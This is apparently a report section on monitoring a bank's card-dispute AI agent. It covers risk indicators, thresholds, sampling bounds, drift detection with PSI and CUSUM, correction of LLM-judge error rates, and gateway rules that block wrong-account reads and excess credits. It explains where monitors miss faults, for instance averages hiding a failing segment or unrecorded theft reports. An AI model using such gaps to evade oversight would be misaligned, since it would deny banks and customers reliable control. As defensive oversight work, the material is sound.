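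| Authority | Refused calls | Calls the gateway refuses ÷ calls it receives | Tool gateway | Prompt injection, or an agent that misunderstands its limits | A new or faulty rule |
| Authority | Suspected misuse | Runs flagged by misuse checks ÷ runs | Traces, staff and customer records | People exploit the agent | More sensitive checks |
| Human oversight | Quick approvals | Approvals within 30 seconds of opening the case ÷ approvals | Approval records | Staff approve without reading | Simpler cases; staff who read the file elsewhere |
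| Human oversight | Overrides | Proposals that staff reject or change ÷ proposals they review | Approval records | The agent makes worse proposals | New staff; a stricter policy |
| Harm | Complaints | Disputes with a complaint within 28 days ÷ disputes | Complaints system, case system | Customers suffer more errors | An easier complaint form |
| Harm | Net loss | Wrongful credits plus compensation, minus recoveries | Ledger, loss records | Larger or more frequent errors | One unusual case; more disputes |

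Counting tool calls per run can reveal a fault that reviewers of the agent's answers would miss. ZenML's *Production AI Framework for Retail Banking Chatbot* describes a banking agent that made three database calls to find an account balance when one would have been enough. Checks on the meaning of its answers didn't detect this, but a check on its behaviour did. ZenML's description is second-hand and doesn't establish how common the problem is. Needless calls are also a privacy concern when an agent opens customers' files.

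Some falling indicators also need attention. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports the OCC's warning that a person who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. If overrides fell from 6% to 1%, the agent might have improved, but if quick approvals rose from 12% to 30% over the same months, it would be more likely that staff had stopped checking.

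A low number of complaints is also weak evidence of good work. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or if they don't know they can. In the Lopez case, the woman whose file the agent opened by mistake had no reason to complain, because she didn't know it had happened.

### Setting thresholds

Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current monitoring, so a bank can't look up the right numbers. It can base them on the agent's past behaviour or on the loss the bank is willing to bear, or set them at zero.

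When an indicator has no obviously correct value, a bank can base its thresholds on past behaviour. Suppose the card-dispute agent escalates 7.6%, 8.3%, 7.9% and 8.2% of its runs in the four weeks of its reference period. The average is 8.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If the bank investigates any week more than three standard deviations from the average, its limits are about 7.1% and 8.9%. If weeks differed only by chance, the limits for 20,000 independent runs a week would be narrower, at 7.4% and 8.6%, but holidays and billing cycles also affect the rate. Four weeks is a short period for estimating this variation, so the limits should be provisional.

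With this method, however, the bank accepts any fault the agent had from the start. If the agent opened 20 wrong files in each week of the reference period, the bank would treat 20 a week as normal.

A limit on losses avoids that problem for errors that cost money. If the bank will bear $2,000 a week in wrongful credits, and each costs it $90 on average, it can accept 22 a week, or 0.18% of the agent's 12,000 weekly credits. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so the $2,000 could come from the existing loss limit for card operations. This method makes a manager decide how much error is acceptable. But 22 wrongful credits of $500 would cost $11,000 and still be within the limit of 22, so the bank needs a limit in dollars as well. The method also works badly for privacy breaches, which have no obvious price.

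Zero tolerance suits clear breaches of the purpose statement. It means that the bank investigates every case, though it may still expect some. This requires a check that covers all runs and rarely makes mistakes, such as a comparison of two account numbers. Zero tolerance would be a poor choice for an LLM judge's opinion of a letter's tone, because even a good judge would report some false breaches every week.

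Once staff know a threshold, they may change their behaviour to meet it. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues described this as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it for control. If managers punished approvals under 30 seconds, an employee could leave each case open for 31 seconds without reading it. The bank should therefore also review the outcomes of cases staff approved. It should require the risk function's agreement before the business changes a threshold, and keep the old value on record.

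The participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to find. For instance, response times are easy to collect, so a dashboard can fill up with them while nobody counts wrong files.

### When a review finds no breaches

Some faults need a person to find them. A program can compare account numbers, but it may not recognize that a letter gives a misleading reason for refusing credit. Even if reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no misleading letters, the true rate could still be well above zero.

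To see how high it could be, let *p* be the chance that a run contains a misleading letter. The chance of finding none in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^3000. The highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

```
(1 - p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, or about 0.1%
```

At 20,000 runs a week, 0.1% is 20 misleading letters a week. This value of *p* is the upper 95% confidence limit, which statisticians often estimate with the "rule of three" by dividing three by the number of cases reviewed.

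| Runs reviewed, with no breach | Upper 95% limit | Breaches a week that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The upper limit rises quickly if the reviewers find any breaches. One breach in 3,000 runs raises it to about 0.16%, or 32 breaches a week, and three raise it to about 0.26%, or 52 a week.

These limits assume that reviewers recognize every breach. If they notice only 80%, finding none in 3,000 runs is consistent with up to 25 breaches a week instead of 20. The result also applies only to the configuration they reviewed. At 500 reviews a week, it takes six weeks to reach 3,000, so if the supplier changes the model every month, the bank will never have 3,000 reviews of the same agent. This is a good reason to have programs check every run against the rules they can test.

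One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that the uncertainty in monitoring results is "in fact, ignored". A dashboard can correct this by showing "0 of 3,000, up to 0.1%" instead of "0%". It should also avoid percentage changes for small counts. An agent with a steady average of two breaches a week will have four or more in about one week out of seven, and the dashboard would then show breaches up by at least 100% even though the underlying rate had not changed.

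An LLM judge can make an estimate from a small human sample more precise. Suppose the judge flags faults in 4.0% of the week's 20,000 runs, and people review a random 500 of them. The reviewers find faults in 28 runs, or 5.6%, while the judge flagged 21, or 4.2%. The judge's rate was 1.4 percentage points too low in the sample, so the bank adds 1.4 to the judge's overall rate of 4.0% and gets 5.4%. If the judge missed ten of the 28 faulty runs and wrongly flagged three others, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the human sample alone.

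*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to continuous monitoring. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder partway through, while another model supplied most of the labels. The combined method significantly reduced the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models reduced it further. The experiment used question answering and a sudden, artificial change, so the gain for a bank could be smaller. The method also helps little with very rare faults, because the human-labelled sample may contain no such faults to show how often the labelling model gets them wrong.

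*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends a cheaper arrangement in which judges screen everything and people review the flagged cases. It also calls for people to check the judges periodically. For the card-dispute agent, those checks should include runs the judge passed, because reviewing only flagged runs would reveal its false alarms but not the problems it missed.

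The judge can change as well. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025), a finance paper, warns that scores can shift between model versions and hide a real decline in performance. If the bank replaces its judge, it can have the old and new judges grade the same 500 runs before comparing this month's scores with last month's.

### How an average hides a failing segment

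Suppose the supplier updates the language model and the agent gets slightly better at handling disputes in English but much worse at handling those in Spanish. The figures below cover a full week before and after the change.

| Language of the dispute | Runs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,000 | 18,240 (96%) | 18,430 (97%) |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 780 (78%) |
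| All | 20,000 | 19,190 (95.95%) | 19,210 (96.05%) |

Overall accuracy rises by a tenth of a point, but errors in Spanish increase from 50 to 220 a week. A manager who saw only the bottom row would think the update had gone well.

The bank would have to estimate these figures, because people review only a sample of runs. A random sample of 500 would include about 25 in Spanish, too few for a useful estimate. If the true accuracy for Spanish were 78%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Reviewing 200 Spanish runs and 300 English ones instead would reduce that margin to about 6 points.

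The overall figure then needs weights, as it does when the bank chooses traces by outcome. If reviewers find 44 errors among the 200 Spanish runs (22%) and 9 among the 300 English ones (3%), the weighted error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 22%, or about 4.0%, compared with 10.6% in the raw sample.

An average can also change when the results for every segment stay the same. If the agent is right in 98% of simple disputes and 88% of complex ones, its overall accuracy is 97% when a tenth of disputes are complex and 96% when a fifth are. That decline comes from the mix of disputes, so retraining or replacing the agent would be the wrong response.

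Useful segments for this agent include language, type of dispute, amount and the channel the customer used. Each extra segment increases the chance of a false alarm, so the bank should choose them in advance. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* notes that metrics can systematically give lower scores to some groups. For example, an LLM judge that is weak in Spanish could mark down good Spanish letters. The bank should therefore check a poor result with people who know the segment.

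### Three views of the same data

Operators and directors need different dashboard pages, because an operator needs to stop a bad credit, while a director needs to know whether the agent should keep its authority. Rao and colleagues treat how often to monitor as an open question. For the card-dispute agent, it makes sense to base the frequency on how soon each reader can act.

| | Operators | Model-risk managers | Board or examiner |
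|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Within seconds or minutes | Weekly | Quarterly, and on request |
| Main contents | Individual breaches, refused calls, tool failures, delays, cases waiting for approval | All fifteen indicators with ranges, thresholds, segments and configurations | Material breaches, customers harmed, losses, overdue repairs, major changes |
| Level of detail | One run or tool call | One agent, with comparisons across agents | All important agents, with access to evidence |
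| Typical decision | Pause a tool or correct a case | Investigate, tighten a limit or require a new validation | Accept the risk, pay for a repair or withdraw the agent |

Operators also need ordinary technical measures. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) extends the usual software monitoring with measures of document retrieval and of delays in model and tool calls. If `read_transactions` slowed from 0.4 seconds to 20, customers would wait and the agent might start repeating calls. The board doesn't need to see the delay unless it causes harm.

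Model-risk managers need some dashboard pages that cover several agents. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues for organizing dashboards by capability, such as summarizing or writing, instead of by task. Suppose six agents write letters with the same model, and reviewers check 200 letters from each. If the error rate rises from 3% to 5%, each agent's bad letters go from 6 to 10, which could easily be chance. The total for all six goes from 36 to 60, which is much less likely to be chance. The approach is less suitable for monitoring what agents are allowed to do, because each has its own permissions. Its proponents also accept that some high-risk uses need individual oversight.

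Below is a shortened version of the managers' page for the card-dispute agent in the week of 16–22 November 2026. The header would give the agent's owner (the head of card operations), risk tier (2), configuration (31, since 9 November), purpose statement version (5) and number of runs (20,000).

| Indicator | Reading | 95% range | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched credits | 60 of 12,000 (0.50%) | Full count | 0.60% | Within limit |
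| Wrong outcomes, all customers | 4.0%, weighted, from 500 reviews | 2.1–5.8% | 6% | Within limit |
| Wrong outcomes, Spanish | 44 of 200 (22%) | 16–28% | 6% | Breach |
| Tool calls per run | 3.4 | Full count | 3.6 | Within limit |
| Wrong-account reads | 20 of 19,900 (0.10%); 100 unknown | Full count | 0 | Breach |
| Unapproved credits | 0 of 11,900 disputes | Full count | 0 | Within limit |
| Quick approvals | 270 of 900 (30%) | Full count | 20% | Breach |
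| Complaints, disputes of 19–25 October | 88 of 19,600 (0.45%) | Full count | 0.60% | Within limit |
| Net loss, disputes of 19–25 October | $1,450 | Full count | $2,000 | Within limit |

The complaints and losses come from an earlier week, before configuration 31, so they are not evidence that the new version is safe, though a reader who missed the dates could easily think they were. Each breach should link to the runs behind it, so a manager can go from "20 wrong-account reads" to the traces.

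The board's page could summarise this in a few sentences: the agent opened 20 unrelated files in one week, its decisions in Spanish worsened after the model changed, and the head of card operations must report on both by a given date. Giving the whole agent one colour or score would be a mistake, because six readings within their limits could then outweigh three breaches. The OCC doesn't require banks to combine their AI risks into a single total.

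National Law Review reports that the oversight part of the OCC's framework includes confirming that leadership and the board receive appropriate reports. An examiner might start with the board's page, but would probably also want the definitions, the history of the thresholds and a few runs that the examiner chooses. The bank should be able to reproduce an old report exactly for the examiner, even if records that arrived late have since changed the figures.

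### What banks have published

Banks have published little under their own names about how they monitor agents in practice. None seems to have released a full set of indicators, thresholds and readings, though engineering blogs and conference talks may contain more than the trade press.

The most substantial material comes from Singapore. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes three documents from Project MindForge, an industry project led by MAS: a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*, the second phase involved twelve banks, including Citi, DBS, HSBC and UBS. The case studies cover DBS, Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

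Yeo reports that DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository that supports monitoring throughout their life. According to *Project MindForge Phase 2 Q2 Virtual Webinar* (2025), a notice from the Investment Management Association of Singapore (IMAS), the bank has more than 370 AI uses and 1,500 models. If a bank took weekly readings of fifteen indicators for each of 370 uses, it would have 5,550 readings a week and would have to show its managers mainly the exceptions.

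American banks have described some of their agents. Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One’s AI stairway to heaven* presents Capital One's Chat Concierge as one of the industry's first agents in live use. LangChain's *The Definitive Guide to Financial Services Agents in Production* says that J.P. Morgan strengthened evaluation and human review as it developed Ask DAVID, a research assistant. LangChain sells software for building agents, and its statement about evaluation is too general to give another bank an indicator to copy.

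Limited use may partly explain why banks publish so little about their thresholds and error rates. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, an executive at the consulting firm Capgemini estimates that fewer than about 10% of firms have put critical AI workloads into production. Banks may also prefer not to publish thresholds that fraudsters could use or error rates that customers' lawyers could quote.

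UOB, another Singapore bank, has named specific measures, although they concern fairness in its AI models rather than the actions of agents. The Asian Banker's *UOB strengthens responsible AI governance for enterprise deployment* reports that the bank monitors demographic parity and equal opportunity with automated alerts and dashboards. For a card-dispute agent, demographic parity would compare the share of customers in each group who receive a credit, and equal opportunity would compare that share only among customers with valid disputes. If one group submitted more invalid disputes, demographic parity could show a gap even though the agent treated every valid dispute alike. Equal opportunity would avoid that problem, but people would have to review enough refused disputes in each group to find out which were valid.

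## Detecting drift in an agent's behaviour

If the card-dispute agent escalated 8% of its runs in the reference period and now escalates 6.8%, the agent may have changed, or customers may be bringing easier disputes. In the second case, going back to an older language model would not help, so the bank has to find the cause of a change as well as detect it.

### Four sources of change

| What changed | Example | Telemetry that shows it |
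|---|---|---|
| Cases | A shop's payment fault leads to hundreds of disputes over duplicate charges | Types, amounts and languages of disputes in the case system |
| Model | The supplier updates the language model | The model named in each response; results on fixed test cases |
| Prompt or tools | `read_transactions` starts to return pending payments | Configuration number; size of tool results |
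| Reference documents | A new edition of the dispute procedures asks customers for less evidence | Document identifiers in the retrieval spans |

According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework says that model updates, prompts and third-party modifications can change a system's behaviour. A change in the cases the agent handles can produce the same readings, so it makes sense to rule that out first.

To distinguish drift from a change in the mix of disputes, the bank can recalculate the current escalation rate using the reference period's mix. Suppose the agent escalates 20% of disputes over goods that never arrived and 5% of all others. In the reference period, disputes over missing goods made up 20% of the total, which gives an overall escalation rate of 8%. If their share falls to 12%, the overall rate falls to 6.8%, even though the agent treats each type of dispute as before. Applying the reference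 period's mix to the current rates for each type still gives 8%, so the agent hasn't drifted.

If the recalculated rate has fallen too, the version fields in the traces may show what changed and when. If two changes were made in the same week, these fields can't separate their effects, but the bank can run the same test disputes with the new prompt and the old documents, then with the old prompt and the new documents. This works only if the bank has kept the old versions, and it may be unable to test a previous model that the supplier has withdrawn. A new edition of a document should affect only the runs that retrieved it, so comparing those runs with the others offers another clue.

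### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of proportions has moved from a reference. Banks use it to check whether the inputs to credit-scoring models are stable. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most widely used measure of its kind. The PSI can also compare the proportion of an agent's calls that go to each tool with a reference.

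Let *r* be a tool's share of all calls in the reference period and *c* its current share. Give each tool the score ln(*c*/*r*), the natural logarithm of the ratio. The score is positive for a tool that has become more common and negative for one that has become rarer. Doubling and halving give scores of equal size, 0.69 and −0.69. Now average the scores over the current calls, which means weighting each score by *c*, and then over the reference calls, weighting by *r*. The index is the difference between these averages:

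```
PSI = sum of c × ln(c/r)  -  sum of r × ln(c/r)
    = sum of (c - r) × ln(c/r)
```

The index is zero if no share has changed. Every share that has changed adds a positive amount, because *c* − *r* and ln(*c*/*r*) have the same sign, so a rise in one tool's share can't cancel out a fall in another's.

Suppose the bank calculates the index for disputes of $300 to $500, in which the agent makes about 5,000 tool calls a week.

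| Tool | Reference | Current | *c* − *r* | ln(*c*/*r*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_transactions` | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| `send_letter` | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `issue_credit` | 15% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.051 |
| `escalate` | 10% | 5% | −0.05 | −0.693 | 0.035 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.091 |

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. This week's index of 0.091 would pass, even though credits have risen by two-thirds, from 750 to 1,250, and escalations have halved, from 500 to 250. If the average credit is $400, the agent is paying out an extra $200,000 a week. Some of that may be justified, but someone should check how much.

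The index missed the problem because it gives every tool equal importance, while the bank cares much more about credits and escalations than about letters. The 0.1 line also takes no account of how much data the bank has. du Pisanie and colleagues report this criticism and note that the level chance alone could produce falls as the sample grows. With four tools and 5,000 independent calls, chance would push the index above about 0.0016 in only one week out of 20, so a reading of 0.091 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 50 calls, the equivalent level is about 0.16, and a bank that used the 0.1 line would get regular false alarms. (Calls within a run are related, so the real levels would be somewhat higher.)

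Statistical significance is a poor substitute for the rule of thumb, because in a large sample even a trivial change is significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a *p*-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would consider the change important.

For the important tools, it is better to limit the relative change in each share. Here the change is 67% for credits and 50% for escalations, so a limit of 25% would catch both. A similar measure, the largest relative change in any category, is discussed by du Pisanie and colleagues, who warn that it is too sensitive to small categories. A tool that went from 0.1% to 0.2% of calls would show a change of 100%. The bank could therefore apply the limit to `issue_credit` and `escalate` and keep the PSI as a general summary.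 It also needs a separate alert for tools new to the agent, because a reference share of zero makes the PSI infinite.

Individual measures are more useful than a single index, because averaging more measures together makes it easier to miss a large change in one of them. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures that include which tools an agent picks, in what order, and with what values. Drift counts as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three periods in a row. The choice of tools has a weight of one-twelfth, so if that measure fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.92.

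Rath's results should also be treated with caution because they come from 847 simulated workflows, with no deployed agents, and depend on the simulation's assumptions. Rath reports task success rates of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. The study concerns groups of agents with long shared histories, whereas the card-dispute agent starts each run afresh and has less opportunity to build up errors.

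### A chart that adds up small changes

A small but lasting change can stay within weekly limits for a long time. The bank's limits for the escalation rate were 7.1% and 8.9%, three standard deviations on either side of 8.0%. If the true rate settled at 7.7%, one standard deviation lower, the bank would wait an average of 44 weeks for a reading outside the limits.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is much faster because it adds up small differences. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. To watch for a fall, the bank subtracts each week's rate from 8.0, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The allowance is usually half the smallest change worth detecting. For a change of 0.3 percentage points, that gives:

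```
new total = max(0, old total + 8.0 - this week's rate - 0.15)
```

The bank might set the alarm at 1.5, or five standard deviations.

| Week | Escalation rate | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.9% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 7.7% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 7.4% | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 7.5% | 0.35 | 1.55 (alarm) |

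None of these weeks is outside the old limits, but the running total passes 1.5 in week 7. It was last at zero in week 2, which suggests the change began around week 3, so the bank should check what it or its supplier released then. A second running total would be used to detect rises.

With these settings, the chart takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm about once in 900 weeks. Both figures assume that weeks are independent and that the bank knows the true average and standard deviation. With only four weeks of reference data, false alarms could be much more common.

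Daily readings detect small changes only slightly sooner than weekly ones, because each reading is noisier. If days varied independently and both charts had the same rate of false alarms, the daily chart would take about 30 days to detect a fall from 8.0% to 7.5%, and the weekly chart about five weeks. The gain is greater for large changes. The daily chart would detect a fall to 4% in about three days, without waiting for the end of the week. In practice, weekends differ from weekdays, so the bank would have to compare each day with the same day of the week in the reference period.

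The bank must compare each week with a fixed reference. If it compared each week only with the one before, the escalation rate could fall by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 8% to 3% in under a year, without a single unusual reading.

### Rerunning the same tasks every day

Live cases vary, so the bank also needs a fixed set of test cases. It could write 50 fictional disputes, record the correct account, decision and amount for each, and have the agent handle them every day using test copies of its tools, so that no money moves. Because the disputes stay the same, they can't be the cause of any change in the results.

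Researchers have tracked drift in chatbots for years. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every day and every month. The best-known result comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each version was asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

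The models are long obsolete, but the study still shows why a bank's reference tasks need a mixture of correct outcomes. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about as well as someone who gave the same answer every time. Similarly, if all 50 disputes deserved a credit, an agent that credited everyone would score 100%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, which a bank could detect by measuring output length, without grading any answers. OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so the study is evidence of how much an update can change a model, but it provides little evidence about unannounced changes.

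A single rerun can mislead because agents vary between identical runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration appeared to raise the score by 0.300. In repeat tests, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' overall test scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between repeats. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs of the test per agent, and a two-point difference takes 10.

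A set of 50 disputes gives noisier scores. If the agent has a 90% chance of passing each one, its daily score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. An overnight fall from 90% to 60% would be obvious the first morning, but a fall to 84% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting fall of 5 points, the bank would need about 12 runs of the whole set before the change and 12 after it. At one run a day, the later runs would take 12 days.

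Results for individual tasks can give an earlier warning than the average. If the agent has passed a particular dispute 30 times out of 30, then fails it three days in a row, the failures are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if its true failure rate on that dispute were 10%, the probability of three consecutive failures would be one in a thousand.

The amount of variation also depends on what the bank compares. *LLM Output Drift* uses "drift" to mean differences between repeated runs under the same conditions, so it measures the variation that a test for change over time has to allow for. It ran five models 16 times under each set of conditions. At a temperature of zero, four of the five wrote identical database queries every time, but only two answered questions about company filings identically every time. This suggests that the bank should compare the account, decision and amount in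 each reference task, and ignore the wording of the letter.

Some variation comes from the test setup. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts and the environment among the causes of inconsistent results. If the test copy of `read_transactions` is down for an hour, the agent will fail many of the tasks, so the bank should record tool failures separately and repeat the affected runs. It should also withhold some of the tasks from the team that writes the prompt, or the team may improve the agent's score on the 50 disputes without improving its work.

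### Checking whether the supplier changed the model

A much cheaper test checks only the language model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. They estimate that hourly checks of GPT-4.1 would cost 14 cents a year.

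Hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Two were among the four services on Microsoft's Azure, and none were among OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the 37 cases are evidence that outputs shifted, not that providers secretly replaced their models.

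For a bank, the main limitation is access to the necessary probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also treats low cost as a central aim, which matters to researchers who watch hundreds of models. A bank with a few models can afford to rerun its reference disputes, but where the one-token test is available, an alarm would be a good reason to run the full set immediately.

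### Correcting an LLM judge

Unlike reference tasks, this week's letters to customers have no known answers, but an LLM judge can grade them all if the bank corrects for the judge's mistakes. The judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound letters that it passes. Suppose human checks have found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the judge flags 8% of this week's letters.

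Let *t* be the true share of faulty letters. The judge flags 80% of those, plus 5% of the sound ones:

```
0.08 = 0.80t + 0.05(1 - t)
0.08 = 0.05 + 0.75t
t    = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04
```

The true failure rate is 4%, half of what the judge reported. In general:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
```

If the agent sent 20,000 letters, 800 were faulty. The judge flagged 640 of those and missed 160. It also flagged 960 of the 19,200 sound letters, so three out of five flagged letters were sound.

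*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 correction and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. If the bank estimated the judge's error rates from 400 sound letters and 100 faulty ones, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimated rate would fall from 4% to 2.7%.

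People could get a more precise estimate by grading 500 random letters themselves, with a margin of about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, although a judge did on an easier test. The advantage of the correction is that the bank can reuse the same human labels next week.

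Subtracting the average gap between the judge's and reviewers' failure rates works when the reviews come from the same week as the letters, but reusing old labels requires the formula above. Here the gap is 4 points. If the true failure rate later rose to 12%, the judge would flag 14% of letters. Subtracting the old gap would give 10%, while the formula would give the correct 12%.

Both methods fail if the judge itself changes. If an update lowered its specificity from 95% to 91%, the judge would flag 11.8% of letters from an unchanged agent, and the old correction would convert this to an estimated failure rate of 9.1%, more than double the true rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades. It changes the judge by replacing it with a smaller model, or by telling the same model to give the lower score when a case falls between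 two.

The bank can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of old letters and having the judge grade them again every day. The letters don't change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this with 12 essays and found that one judge refused all 12 after its supplier restricted access. That change was easy to spot, but a bank would need many more than 12 letters to notice that a judge had become slightly stricter. Small movements in scores are normal. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge graded the same 200 answers per task ten times, and the 95% ranges for its average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide.

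Agreement between several judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three judges agreed on 92.4% of their labels for how agents' violations related to their tasks. But Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.045. Nearly all the cases had the same label, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Two judges that each flagged a random 4% of letters would also agree about 92% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that agreement among models isn't sufficient validation and recommends comparing judges with human or task-based criteria. For rare faults, the bank should look at how many human-confirmed failures each judge caught.

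### When the agent has always been wrong

Drift detection can miss an agent that has been wrong from the start. If the card-dispute agent has refused valid claims since its first day, its tool shares will match the reference, the CUSUM will stay near zero, and the reference tasks may not reveal the error if none of them covers that kind of claim. These steady readings could make the bank more confident in a faulty agent.

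The objection is correct about measures of change, and the best way to address it is to check the reference period itself once its outcomes are known. Lenders have long had to work this way. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender accepts 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5% and must wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. Stability measures give the lender some warning in the meantime.

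Outcomes of card disputes arrive sooner, as complaints, evidence from shops and reversed credits. Suppose the agent refused 6,000 disputes in one week of the reference period. Within 28 days, 50 of those customers complained and staff agreed that the bank owed them a credit, so at least 0.8% of the refusals were wrong. Reviewers then checked 300 refusals at random and found 12 wrong, or 4%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be between about 2% and 7%. At 4%, about 240 refusals that week were wrong, and complaints revealed roughly one in five of them.

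The bank should then stop using that period as its reference, because an agent that returned to its earlier behaviour would repeat the fault. Complaints are also one-sided, because a customer who receives a credit by mistake has no reason to object. The bank therefore has to look for wrongful credits in the evidence that shops send or in its own reviews.

Outcomes that arrive late may reflect a configuration that the bank no longer uses, but the bank can still use them to improve the faster indicators. If the share of credits jumped in September and that month's outcomes were no worse than usual, the limit on that share may be too tight. If wrongful refusals rose in October while every indicator stayed within its limits, the bank needs an indicator that would have detected the rise.

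## Detecting unexpected tool actions

Drift can take weeks to show up in a trend, but `issue_credit` posts a payment in 0.6 seconds, so the bank has to check individual calls and runs to find a single bad tool call. Rules written from the purpose statement give a definite answer. Limits on totals, statistics on the order of calls, and language models that read traces can find unexpected actions the rules miss, but they raise more false alarms.

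### Rules from the purpose statement

The tool gateway can check each call against the purpose statement before forwarding it. These are four possible rules for the card-dispute agent:

| Rule | Calls it covers | The call passes only if |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool | All | The tool is one of the agent's four, and the case is open in the dispute log |
| Right account | `read_transactions`, `issue_credit` | The account in the call is the account in the case, and a read goes back no more than 120 days |
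| Credit total | `issue_credit` | Earlier credits on the case plus this one do not exceed the disputed amount |
| Prior approval | `issue_credit` | If the disputed amount exceeds $500 or the customer reported a theft, an employee has already approved at least the new total |

The right-account rule would stop the Lopez error at the first read. If the agent credited an $84 charge twice, the credit-total rule would block the second credit because the $168 total would exceed the disputed amount. The prior-approval rule would block the first of the two $400 credits on the $800 dispute, but allow the $620 credit that an employee had approved.

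The credit-total rule can miss credits sent close together. If the agent's software sent two $84 credits a tenth of a second apart, the ledger would show no earlier credit when the gateway checked either of them. The gateway therefore also has to count credits it has passed on that aren't yet posted to the ledger.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a rule can't run, for example because the case system is down. The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could be stronger where an agent's failure could have greater consequences. On that principle, the gateway could refuse all credits and reads during the outage but still allow `escalate`.

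If the underlying data is right, these rules rarely raise a false alarm. Their main weakness is that they can only use facts recorded in a field. A customer who writes that her purse vanished on the bus has probably reported a theft, but if the theft box in the case system is blank, a $300 credit passes without approval. The rules also can't check whether the customer deserved the credit.

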